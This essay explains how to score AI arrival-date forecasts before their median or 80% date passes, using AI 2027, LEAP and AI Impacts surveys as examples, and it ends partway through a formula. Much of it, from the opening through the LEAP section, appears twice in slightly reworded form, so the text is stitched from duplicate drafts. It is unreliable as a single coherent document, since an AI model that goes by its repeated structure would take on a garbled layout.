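# How to score AI timeline forecasts before their 50% or 80% date has passed

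## What does a forecast of an AI arrival date claim?

An AI timeline forecast gives the probability that some advanced form of artificial intelligence will exist by each future date. Forecasters choose different milestones. Many use artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose name for a system that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Others forecast when software will take over all programming, or when machines will outperform humans at every task. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) lists surveys of AI experts going back to 2009. Forecasts now also come from prediction markets, models that extrapolate computing power, and individuals who publish their own numbers and revise them in public. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes a shift in forecasts over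 five years from mid-century towards the near term, with markets and compute-based models now centred on the 2030s.

Most forecast dates for AI's arrival have not yet passed, but people already say that some forecasters were right or wrong. Whether those verdicts are justified depends on what the forecaster claimed. Someone who says "2030" may mean that 2030 is the most likely year, that AI is as likely to arrive before 2030 as after it, or that they would be very surprised if AI had not arrived by 2031. One person's dates for these three claims can be decades apart, so we need to know which claim they made before we score the forecast.

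### Reading a distribution

A forecaster who takes the uncertainty seriously gives a distribution over arrival dates, spreading 100% of probability over all the years in which the milestone might arrive. The invented example below shows a forecast made at the end of 2026. The years 2045 and 2075 stand in for a long tail that a real forecaster would spread over many decades.

| Year of arrival | Probability | Cumulative probability by the end of the year |
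|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 20% | 30% |
| 2029 | 15% | 45% |
| 2030 | 10% | 55% |
| 2031 | 10% | 65% |
| 2032 | 5% | 70% |
| 2033 | 5% | 75% |
| 2034 | 5% | 80% |
| 2045 | 10% | 90% |
| 2075 | 10% | 100% |

The right-hand column shows the cumulative probability, F(t), which is the probability the forecaster gives to the milestone arriving by date t. A percentile date is the date at which F(t) reaches a given probability. The 80% date here is the end of 2034, when F(t) = 0.8. The 50% date is called the median, and the forecaster thinks the milestone is equally likely to arrive before or after it. F(t) passes 50% during 2030, so the median falls in that year.

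The modal year, or mode, is the single most likely year of arrival. Here it is 2028, which has the largest entry in the middle column and is two years before the median. Calling 2028 the most likely year is a weak claim, because the forecaster gives a four-in-five chance that the milestone arrives in some other year.

The mean, which is the sum of each year multiplied by its probability, is 2035.7. This is later than the 80% date because the last 10% of the probability is on 2075. Moving that 10% to 2175 would raise the mean by ten years without changing the mode, the median or the 80% date. A forecaster who puts any probability on "never" has no finite mean, though they may still have a median. This is a decent reason to ignore means when discussing AI arrival dates.

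An AI arrival date can't be earlier than today, but it can be delayed without limit, so a forecast's distribution extends much further on the late side than on the early side. The mode therefore usually comes before the median, and the median before the mean.

The probability spent is F(today), the share of the forecaster's original probability that lay on dates now past. If the AI has not arrived by the start of 2029, the probability spent is 30% for the forecaster in the table. Anyone who summarized the forecast by its mode, as "the 2028 prediction", would then call it wrong, even though 70% of the probability would remain. Until the AI arrives, statisticians call its arrival date right-censored, because observers know only that it lies after a certain date.

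The log score and the Brier score are formulas for grading forecasts, and lower is better for both. The log score is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so if the milestone arrived in 2028, the invented forecaster would score 1.61 using natural logarithms. The Brier score is the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The 55% on arrival by the end of 2030 would therefore score about 0.20 if the milestone came in time and 0.30 if it did not. Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that forecasters expect their best score when they report what they believe.

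### What the authors of AI 2027 believed about 2027

The best-known confusion between a mode and a median concerns AI 2027, a detailed scenario that a small group of forecasters published in April 2025. In the scenario, AI systems approach full automation of coding at the leading company early in 2027. Within about a year, they improve themselves into superintelligence, AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, was the lead author. Eli Lifland also worked on it, focusing towards the end on the accompanying forecasts of dates.

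In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview of August 2026, Lifland said that the scenario's timing roughly matched Kokotajlo's median when the writing began in early 2024. Kokotajlo's median had moved later by publication, but changing the timing of the whole story would have taken a great deal of work. Lifland said that basically everyone on the team still considered 2027 the most likely year or close to it. Many readers, seeing the year in the title, took the scenario for a confident prediction of 2027.

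At publication, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. So both thought AGI would more likely than not arrive after 2027, the year in their title.

The difference began to matter in January 2026, when newspapers reported that the group had pushed back its dates. The group's organisation, the AI Futures Project, responded with *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, which sorted the newspapers' errors by type. The Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror had compared the old mode with the output of a new model. The Washington Post had also compared the old mode with Kokotajlo's new median. Several articles implied that the group had once been confident of 2027.

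Confusing Kokotajlo's mode with his median makes his forecast appear to have moved about a year more than it did. His median went from 2028 to December 2030, a shift of about two and a half years under Lifland's convention of treating a year given without a month as the middle of that year. Measuring from his 2027 mode instead gives about three and a half years. The extra year is the gap between his mode and his median on the day of publication, so it doesn't reflect a change of mind.

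The new model can produce two arrival dates from the same uncertain inputs. One is the median date from thousands of runs with randomly drawn inputs. The other is the date from a single run with every input set to its own median. The AI Futures Project pointed out that these dates can differ significantly, because a calculation applied to median inputs need not return the median result. The newspapers used the single-run date. They also treated it as Kokotajlo's view, although the website's default settings at the time were Lifland's.

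A forecaster's own estimate may differ from both dates. In April 2025, two variants of the group's earlier model gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for a "superhuman coder", but Lifland's own median was 2030 because he put some weight on the model being mistaken or missing something. The group calls a figure like his an "all-things-considered" forecast, and a person should be judged on that forecast.

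The complaint is right about the statistics, but the newspapers had some excuse, as the group conceded, because it had not reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently. A scenario with its likeliest year in the title was bound to be read as a prediction of that year, and the same thing could easily happen again. The distribution that Kokotajlo published in early 2026, for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, peaks in 2028, but he gave only about a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, his 10% date was 2027, and his 90% date was after 2050. A headline that gave only one of these years would mislead readers.

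Still, Kokotajlo and Lifland publish numbers, so a reader can recover what they meant. That is harder with a forecast made in words. In March 2025 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, told the US government that it expected powerful AI systems to emerge in late 2026 or early 2027, but it attached no probability. "Expect" could mean that this window was more likely than any other but had only a 30% probability, that it had an even chance, or that it was nearly certain. If the window closes with no such system, a forecast of 90% would receive a Brier penalty of 0.81, and one of 30% would receive 0.09. A grader can't tell from Anthropic's wording which penalty applies.

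A month earlier, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had come closer to describing a distribution. He wrote that AI comparable to a new country of highly intelligent people would come "possibly by 2026 or 2027 (and almost certainly no later than 2030)". This gives a low or middling probability for 2026 or 2027 and a high one for 2030, in words rather than percentages. If "almost certainly" means something like 95%, then 2030 passing without such AI would count against him far more than 2027 would.

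A forecaster can remove most of this ambiguity by giving probabilities for three dates. Lifland, for example, has described his view in 2021 as roughly a 10% chance (or a little more) of transformative AI by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. His median was therefore about 2060, and his 80% date was after 2100, which a reader could not have worked out from the median alone.

### Forecasts with a condition attached

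Some median dates are conditional on the event happening at all. The clearest recent example comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of AI scientists, industry figures, economists and skilled forecasters whom the Forecasting Research Institute surveys repeatedly. Its April and May 2026 survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every primarily non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

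The institute then asked how likely it is that, before 2100, more than half of the panelists will agree that such a system exists, and in what year this will happen if it does. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave a probability of 80%. Assuming it happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, also said 80%, with a median year of 2047.

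It is tempting to report this as "experts expect AGI by 2050". But the 2050 is a conditional median. It divides in half only the 80% of probability on the panel agreeing before 2100, and leaves out the other 20%. To get the overall probability of arrival by 2050, multiply:

0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

So the experts' answers imply about a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. That is halfway between the 50% the experts gave for 2050 and the 75% they gave for 2065, so linear interpolation between the two dates puts the unconditional median at around 2057 or 2058.

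The condition changes the 80% date even more. Given that the panel agrees before 2100, the 80% date should come not long after 2065. Without the condition, it is the end of the century, because the total probability before 2100 is 80%. A critic who said in 2075 that the experts' 80% date had passed would therefore be about 25 years early.

Multiplying the 80% by the 50% gives only an estimate, because both are medians across many people, and the median of a set of products need not equal the product of the medians. For example, suppose three panelists give 95%, 80% and 40% to AGI before 2100 and, given that, put 30%, 50% and 90% on arrival by 2050. The medians are 80% and 50%, and their product is 40%. But the panelists' overall probabilities are 28.5%, 40% and 36%, with a median of 36%. If the same answers were paired differently, so that 95% went with 50%, 80% with 90%, and 40% with 30%,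 the products would be 47.5%, 72% and 12%, with a median of 47.5%. An exact figure would require each panelist's pair of answers. Without those, "about 40%" is a reasonable estimate, but adding a decimal place would overstate its precision.

The panel's question is also unusual because its answer depends on what panelists will say, and only indirectly on what machines can do. The institute once misreported the answers to a question of this type. In an earlier wave, it had asked what share of panelists would say, by 2030, that the state of AI most closely matched a "rapid progress" scenario. The average answer was 23%, which the institute's report presented as a probability rather than a share of panelists. Critics objected, and a correction recorded under the forum post *Introducing LEAP* restored the original wording. The two readings are very different. An expert who felt sure that about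 a quarter of the panel would pick the rapid scenario would give almost no chance to a majority picking it.

Other forecasts are conditional on what happens in the world. Respondents to the 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys had to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". Later in 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland decided that the dates they published from then on would assume development as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it. They acknowledged that they had not been clear on this before. If a government imposed a long pause, a forecast with that assumption would no longer apply and could not fairly be marked wrong, whereas a forecast of what will actually happen, pauses included, could still be scored.

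### How the question moves the answer

A forecast that states a probability, a milestone and a condition may still be less reliable than it looks, because the forecaster's answer depends on how someone asks the question. The longest-running evidence comes from AI Impacts, a research group that since 2016 has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues.

Its surveys use two versions of the question about dates, assigned to respondents at random. In the fixed-probabilities version, half of the respondents estimate how many years it will take for the milestone to have a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of having happened. In the fixed-years version, the other half estimate the chance that it happens within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. Both versions elicit three points on the same cumulative curve, so a person with a settled distribution in mind would give matching answers to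 both. However, the fixed-years version produced later dates in 2016, 2022 and 2023. In the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, the 50% date for machines outperforming humans at everything was roughly 2040 under fixed probabilities and 2057 under fixed years. The published date of 2047 combines answers to both versions.

The choice of milestone has an even larger effect. The surveys ask some respondents when "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) will exist, defined as when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They ask others about "full automation of labour", defined as when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions include an instruction to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. The 50% dates were as follows.

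| Year of the answers | High-level machine intelligence | Full automation of labour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The first three rows come from Grace and colleagues. The last belongs to a survey that AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published only in September 2026, as AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*; the dates are those in Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an account in the Hungarian business press. (Portfolio also gives 2059 rather than 2060 for the 2022 survey, a difference too small to matter here.)

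A gap of half a century or more is very strange, because occupations consist of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see which occupation would take another 56 years to automate. Grace and colleagues call the result surprising and say that they do not know its cause, but they point to two differences between the questions. Only the HLMI version included the instruction to assume that science continues undisrupted. Respondents to the labour version first had to estimate when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then name an occupation that would be among the last. My guess is that thinking about the hardest jobs to automate led respondents to give later dates.

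## What does a forecast of an AI arrival date claim?

An AI timeline forecast gives the probability that some advanced form of artificial intelligence will exist by each future date. Forecasters choose different milestones. Many use artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose name for a system that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Others forecast when software will take over all programming, or when machines will outperform humans at every task. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) lists surveys of AI experts going back to 2009. Forecasts now also come from prediction markets, models that extrapolate computing power, and individuals who publicly state and revise their own estimates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes a shift in forecast dates over five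 years from mid-century towards the near term, with markets and compute-based models now centred on the 2030s.

Most of these dates are still in the future, but people already declare some forecasters right or wrong. Whether that is justified depends on what the forecaster claimed. Someone who says "2030" may mean that 2030 is the most likely year, that AI is as likely to arrive before 2030 as after it, or that it will almost certainly arrive by the end of 2030. One forecaster's dates for these three claims can be decades apart, so scoring has to start with definitions.

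### Reading a distribution

A forecaster who takes the uncertainty seriously spreads 100% of probability over all the years in which the milestone might arrive, producing a distribution over arrival dates. The invented example below is from someone forecasting at the end of 2026. The years 2045 and 2075 stand in for a long tail that a real forecaster would spread over many decades.

| Year of arrival | Probability | Cumulative probability by the end of the year |
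|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 20% | 30% |
| 2029 | 15% | 45% |
| 2030 | 10% | 55% |
| 2031 | 10% | 65% |
| 2032 | 5% | 70% |
| 2033 | 5% | 75% |
| 2034 | 5% | 80% |
| 2045 | 10% | 90% |
| 2075 | 10% | 100% |

The right-hand column lists the cumulative probability F(t), which is the probability the forecaster gives to the milestone arriving by date t. The column can also be used to find a percentile date, the date by which the forecaster gives a stated probability of arrival. The 80% date is the one with F(t) = 0.8, which here is the end of 2034. The 50% date is called the median, and the forecaster thinks arrival before it and arrival after it are equally likely. Here F(t) passes 50% during 2030, so the median falls in that year.

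The modal year, or mode, is the single most likely year of arrival. Here it is 2028, which has the largest entry in the middle column and is two years before the median. The forecaster still thinks there is a four-in-five chance that the milestone arrives in some other year.

The mean, which is the sum of each year multiplied by its probability, is 2035.7. It is later than the 80% date because of the tail. Moving the last 10% from 2075 to 2175 would raise the mean by ten years without changing the mode, the median or the 80% date. A forecaster who puts any probability on "never" has no finite mean, though they may still have a finite median. This sensitivity to the tail is a decent reason to ignore means when discussing AI arrival dates.

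AI can't arrive earlier than today, but it can arrive arbitrarily late, so the forecast distribution extends much further on the late side than on the early side. The mode is therefore usually the earliest date, followed by the median and then the mean.

The probability spent, F(today), is the share of the forecaster's original probability that lay on dates now past. If AI has not arrived by the start of 2029, the probability spent for the forecaster in the table is 30%. Anyone who had summarized the forecast by its mode, as "the 2028 prediction", would call it wrong at that point, even though 70% of the probability remains. Until AI arrives, its arrival date is right-censored, meaning that observers know only that it lies after a certain date.

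Two formulas for grading a forecast are the log score and the Brier score, and lower is better on both. The log score is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so the invented forecaster would score 1.61, using natural logarithms, if the milestone arrived in 2028. The Brier score is the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, coded 0 or 1, so the 55% on arrival by the end of 2030 would score about 0.20 if the milestone came in time and 0.30 if it did not. Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that forecasters expect their best score when they report what they believe.

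### What the authors of AI 2027 believed about 2027

The best-known confusion between a mode and a median concerns AI 2027, a scenario that a small group of forecasters published in April 2025. In the scenario, AI systems approach full automation of coding at the leading company early in 2027. Within about a year, they improve themselves into superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, was the lead author, and Eli Lifland later focused on the accompanying date forecasts.

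In an August 2026 podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland said the scenario's timing roughly matched Kokotajlo's median when the writing began in early 2024. By publication Kokotajlo's median had moved later, but shifting the whole story would have taken a great deal of work. Lifland said basically everyone on the team still saw 2027 as one of the most likely years, or close to the modal one. With the year in the title, though, many readers took the scenario for a confident prediction of 2027.

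When AI 2027 was published, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. Both therefore thought AGI would more likely than not arrive after 2027.

The difference began to matter in January 2026, when newspapers reported that the group had pushed back its dates. The group's organisation, the AI Futures Project, responded with *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, which sorted the newspapers' errors by type. The Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror had compared the old mode with the output of a new model. The Washington Post had also compared the old mode with Kokotajlo's new median. Three outlets, including the Guardian, had implied that the authors were once confident of 2027.

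Confusing the mode with the median makes Kokotajlo's forecast seem to have slipped by an extra year. His median moved from 2028 to December 2030, which is about two and a half years under Lifland's convention of reading a bare year as the middle of that year. Measuring from the scenario's mode of 2027 instead gives about three and a half years. The extra year doesn't reflect a change of mind, because the scenario's year was already a year earlier than Kokotajlo's median when it was published.

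The new model's arrival date depends on how one runs it. One can run it thousands of times, drawing its many uncertain inputs at random, and take the median of the resulting dates. Or one can run it once with every input set to its own median. The AI Futures Project pointed out that these two dates can differ significantly, because a calculation applied to typical inputs need not return the typical result. The newspapers used the single-run date. They also treated it as Kokotajlo's view, although the website's default settings at the time were Lifland's.

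A forecaster's own date can differ from the date their model gives. In April 2025, two variants of the group's earlier model gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for a "superhuman coder", but Lifland's own median was 2030 because he put some weight on the model being flawed or leaving something out. The group calls this kind of figure an "all-things-considered" forecast, and it is the one a forecaster should be scored on.

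The complaint is right about the statistics, but the newspapers had some excuse, as the group conceded, because it had not reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently. A scenario with its most likely year in the title was bound to be read as a prediction of that year, and the same thing could easily happen again. Any single year from the distribution that Kokotajlo published in early 2026, for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, would mislead if reported alone. The distribution peaks in 2028, but he gave only about a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, his 10% date was 2027, and his 90% date was after 2050.

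Still, Kokotajlo and Lifland publish numbers, so a reader can recover what they meant. That is harder with a forecast made in words. In March 2025 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, told the US government that it expected powerful AI systems to emerge in late 2026 or early 2027, but it gave no probability. "Expect" could mean that this was the most likely window, with a probability of only 30%, or that the probability was 50% or close to 100%. A grader therefore can't tell how much to penalize the forecast if the window closes with no such system. The Brier penalty would be 0.81 for a forecast of 90% and 0.09 for a forecast of 30%.

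Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had come closer to describing a distribution a month earlier. He wrote that AI comparable to a new country of highly intelligent people would come "possibly by 2026 or 2027 (and almost certainly no later than 2030)". This gives two points on a probability curve in words instead of percentages. "Possibly" suggests a low or middling probability, and "almost certainly" a high one. If "almost certainly" means something like 95%, then 2030 passing without such AI would count against his forecast far more than 2027 passing without it.

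Three probabilities with dates are enough to remove most of this ambiguity. Lifland has described his 2021 view as roughly a more than 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. His median was therefore about 2060 and his 80% date was after 2100, which a reader could not infer from the median alone.

### Forecasts with a condition attached

Some median dates are conditional on the event happening at all. A clear recent example comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of AI scientists, industry figures, economists and skilled forecasters whom the Forecasting Research Institute surveys repeatedly. Its survey wave of April and May 2026 defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical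 tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The Forecasting Research Institute then asked how likely it is that more than half of the panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and in what year that will happen if it does. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert answered 80% to the first question. For the year, the experts' median was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, also answered 80%, with a median year of 2047.

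It is tempting to report this as "experts expect AGI by 2050". But the 2050 is a conditional median. It divides in half only the 80% of probability on the panel agreeing before 2100, and leaves out the other 20%. To get the overall probability of arrival by 2050, multiply:

0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

So the experts' answers amount to about a 40% chance by 2050. The same calculation gives about 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065. For the unconditional probability to reach 50%, the conditional probability has to reach 62.5%, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. That is halfway between the experts' 50% for 2050 and 75% for 2065, so a straight line between the two dates puts the unconditional median at around 2057 or 2058.

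The condition matters even more for the 80% date. Given that the panel agrees before 2100, the 80% date should fall not long after 2065. Without the condition, it falls at the end of the century, because the total probability of agreement before 2100 is 80%. A critic who announced in 2075 that the experts' 80% date had passed would be about twenty-five years early.

Multiplying the 80% by the 50% gives only an estimate, because both are medians across many people, and the median of a set of products need not equal the product of the medians. Suppose three panelists give 95%, 80% and 40% to AGI before 2100 and, given that, 30%, 50% and 90% to arrival by 2050. The medians are 80% and 50%, and their product is 40%. But the panelists' own overall probabilities of arrival by 2050 are 28.5%, 40% and 36%, with a median of 36%. If the same answers were paired differently, so that 95% went with 50%,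 80% with 90%, and 40% with 30%, the products would be 47.5%, 72% and 12%, with a median of 47.5%. An exact figure would require each panelist's pair of answers. Without those, "about 40%" is a reasonable estimate, but it shouldn't be reported to a decimal place.

The panel's question is also unusual in that its answer depends on what panelists will say, and only indirectly on what machines can do. The institute once misreported the answers to a question of this type. It had asked what share of panelists would, by 2030, say that the state of AI most closely matched a "rapid progress" scenario. The average answer was 23%, which the institute's report presented as a plain probability. After criticism, the institute restored the original wording, a correction recorded under the forum post *Introducing LEAP*. The two readings differ greatly, because an expert could be sure that about a quarter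 of the panel would pick the rapid scenario and therefore give almost no chance to a majority picking it.

Other forecasts depend on conditions in the world. AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, has asked for dates on the assumption that science continues "without major negative disruption". Later in 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland decided that their published dates would from then on assume development as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it. They acknowledged that they had not been clear about this before. If a government imposed a long pause, nobody could fairly mark a forecast with that assumption wrong, though a forecast that took possible pauses into account could still be scored.

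### How the question moves the answer

A forecast that states a probability, a milestone and a condition may still be less reliable than it looks, because the answer depends on how the question is asked. The longest-running evidence comes from AI Impacts, which has asked researchers who publish at leading AI venues nearly the same questions since 2016.

The surveys by Grace and colleagues ask about dates in two ways. Half of the respondents get fixed probabilities and estimate how many years it will take for the milestone to have a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of having happened. The other half get fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50, and estimate how likely the milestone is within each. Both versions ask for three points on the same cumulative curve, so a person with a settled distribution in mind would give matching answers to both. But they report that the fixed-years version produced later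 dates in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys. In the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, the 50% point for machines outperforming humans at every task was 17 years away (about 2040) under fixed probabilities and 34 years away (about 2057) under fixed years, even though the two groups were random halves of the same population, surveyed in the same month. The published figure of 2047 combines the answers to both versions.

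The choice of milestone has an even larger effect. In the surveys, some respondents forecast "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others forecast "full automation of labour", which is reached when machines could do the same for every occupation. Both definitions include an instruction to think about feasibility and ignore adoption. The 50% dates for the two milestones are as follows.

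| Year of the answers | High-level machine intelligence | Full automation of labour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The first three rows come from Grace and colleagues. The last belongs to a survey that AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published only in September 2026, as AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*; the dates are those in Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an account in the Hungarian business press. (Portfolio also gives 2059 rather than 2060 for the 2022 survey, a difference too small to matter here.)

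A gap of half a century or more is very strange, because occupations consist of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see which occupation would take another 56 years to automate. Grace and colleagues call the result surprising and say that they do not know its cause, but they point to two differences between the questions. Only the HLMI version included the instruction about science continuing undisrupted. Respondents on the labour version also had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then think of an occupation that would be among the last. Thinking about the jobs that are hardest to automate seems likely to push a date back, though that is a guess.

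Specialists misread these questions too. The survey told respondents to set aside economic deployment, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes full automation of labour as requiring deployment as well as capability. That misreading would make the gap seem natural, since firms take decades to adopt things.

The surveys also provide a third estimate, which is close to the earlier of the other two. Respondents estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it. Grace and colleagues extrapolated from those answers at a constant rate and got a median of 19 years for an area to reach human-level performance, compared with 24 years for HLMI and 93 for full automation of labour. This is some reason to trust the HLMI figure more than the labour figure, but not a strong one, since all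 three figures rely on answers from the same people.

A survey's "50% date" can also depend on how the answers are combined. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to each respondent's three points, averages the curves, and reports where the average crosses 50%. LEAP's 2050 is the median of individual answers. With either method, the 50% date doesn't show the early part of the curve. The researchers whose average crossed 50% in 2047 had already reached 10% by 2027, the year of Kokotajlo's scenario, so the arrival of HLMI that year would have surprised them but would not have contradicted their forecast.

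The figure also doesn't represent the whole field. For its latest survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, of which 1,580 passed screening. According to Portfolio, the survey team thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less and less at the venues the survey sampled from.

### Medians stated in 2026

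Commentators sort forecasters into camps by the length of their timelines. A workable convention is to call a timeline short if its median is within about five years of the forecast, medium if it is about five to twenty years out, and long beyond that. These labels describe answers better than they describe people, because the same group can get different labels depending on the question and how it is asked. The latest AI Impacts survey counts as medium on one question and long on the other. In 2023, the half of respondents who were given fixed years would have counted as long where the half given fixed probabilities counted as medium.

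The medians below therefore answer different questions, and a later date does not always mean a harder milestone. HLMI covers physical work and LEAP's AGI does not, which should make HLMI the later of the two, yet its median is earlier. Part of the gap may come from LEAP's extra requirements, that the system be a commercial product and that a panel majority be willing to call it AGI. Part is presumably disagreement between the two groups of forecasters. A reader can compare dates directly only within two pairs. Kokotajlo and Lifland forecast the same milestone in the same month, and LEAP's superforecasters and experts answered the same question in the same wave. Kokotajlo and Lifland have both issued updates since.

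| Timeline | Forecaster | Milestone | Median | Condition | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Kokotajlo, January 2026 | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | December 2030 | Unclear whether the date allows for deliberate slowdowns | AI Futures Project |
| Medium | Lifland, January 2026 | Same as Kokotajlo | January 2035 | Same as Kokotajlo | AI Futures Project |
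| Medium | AI researchers, published September 2026 (answers from December 2024) | HLMI: machines better and cheaper at every task | 2042 | No major disruption to science, in the 2023 wording | Portfolio |
| Long | LEAP superforecasters, April–May 2026 | Panel majority agrees that AGI for non-physical work exists | 2047 | Given agreement before 2100, itself 80% likely | Forecasting Research Institute |
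| Long | LEAP experts, April–May 2026 | Same as LEAP superforecasters | 2050 (about 2057 without the condition) | Given agreement before 2100, itself 80% likely | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Long | AI researchers, published September 2026 (answers from December 2024) | Full automation of labour: every occupation automatable | 2098 | None in the 2023 wording | Portfolio |

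## Is a forecaster wrong before the 50% or 80% date, or after it?

Under probability theory, each year without the predicted AI counts a little against a forecaster, according to how much probability they had put on that year. Nothing special happens on the day the median passes. In January 2026, Kokotajlo gave a median of December 2030 for the AI he was forecasting. If 2031 begins without it, some people would say that his forecast has failed, and others would say only that nobody could have judged it until then. Both views treat the median as a deadline, which is easier to use but doesn't follow from probability theory.

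### Treating the date as a deadline

Some predictions do have deadlines. "AGI by 2025" is open until the end of 2025 and wrong if AGI hasn't arrived by then. Inhumain's *AI Prediction Scorecard* (2026), an anonymous web page that grades public predictions about AI, marks a prediction "pending" until its deadline and "wrong" if the deadline passes without the event.

But a distribution has no deadline. If a forecaster's median falls in 2030 and their 80% date is the end of 2034, both dates come from the same belief, and a grader has no basis in that belief for choosing which one to wait for. Waiting for the 50% date also treats a forecaster who put 49% of their probability on dates that have already passed exactly like one who put none there. A few weeks later the first forecaster is graded wrong, though almost nothing has changed.

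Deadlines work even worse when AI arrives early. A grader who records a median of 2070 as "AGI by 2070" would have to mark it correct if AGI came in 2028, even if the forecaster had given 2028 a chance of well under 1%. Inhumain similarly gives no penalty, usually, to people who said something would not happen when it then did, so rules like these rarely count a cautious forecaster as wrong.

A missed date doesn't by itself show that a forecaster was wrong. If forecasters are perfectly calibrated, the milestone arrives by their 50% date half the time and by their 80% date 80% of the time. A rule that fails every forecast whose 80% date passes without arrival would therefore fail a fifth of perfectly calibrated forecasts. If ten such forecasters each predict one of ten unrelated milestones, there is about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) that at least one milestone will not have arrived by its 80%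 date, and critics will naturally write about that miss.

AGI forecasts are correlated. If AGI comes late, everyone with a short timeline misses together, so ten missed medians are much closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gave a good example of how to treat a missed 50% date in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* (November 2025). Anthropic had given no probability for its prediction of powerful AI, so Greenblatt assumed it meant about 50%. He proposed calling the prediction clearly false if, at the start of July 2027, AI systems obviously could not do any of three things: run AI research with virtually no human help, do the remote part of research and development in most scientific fields, or do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. He wrote that a miss shouldn't change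 our views too much on its own, because a calibrated 50% forecast has a substantial chance of being wrong. But he also thought it very important that the prediction's proponents admit the miss and update.

These two demands are compatible. A proponent who says "I only gave it 50%" is right that the error is small, but it is still an error, and they should be slightly less confident in their old view.

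### The charge for elapsed time

How much less? Bayes' theorem gives the answer. To update on an observation, take your credence in each forecast (how likely you think it is to be the right one), multiply it by the probability that the forecast gave to what you observed, and rescale the results so that they add up to 100%. Here the observation is that nothing has arrived by today. A forecast gave this a probability of 1 − F(today), so that is the number to multiply by. Taking minus the logarithm turns it into a charge:

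charge for elapsed time = −log(1 − F(today))

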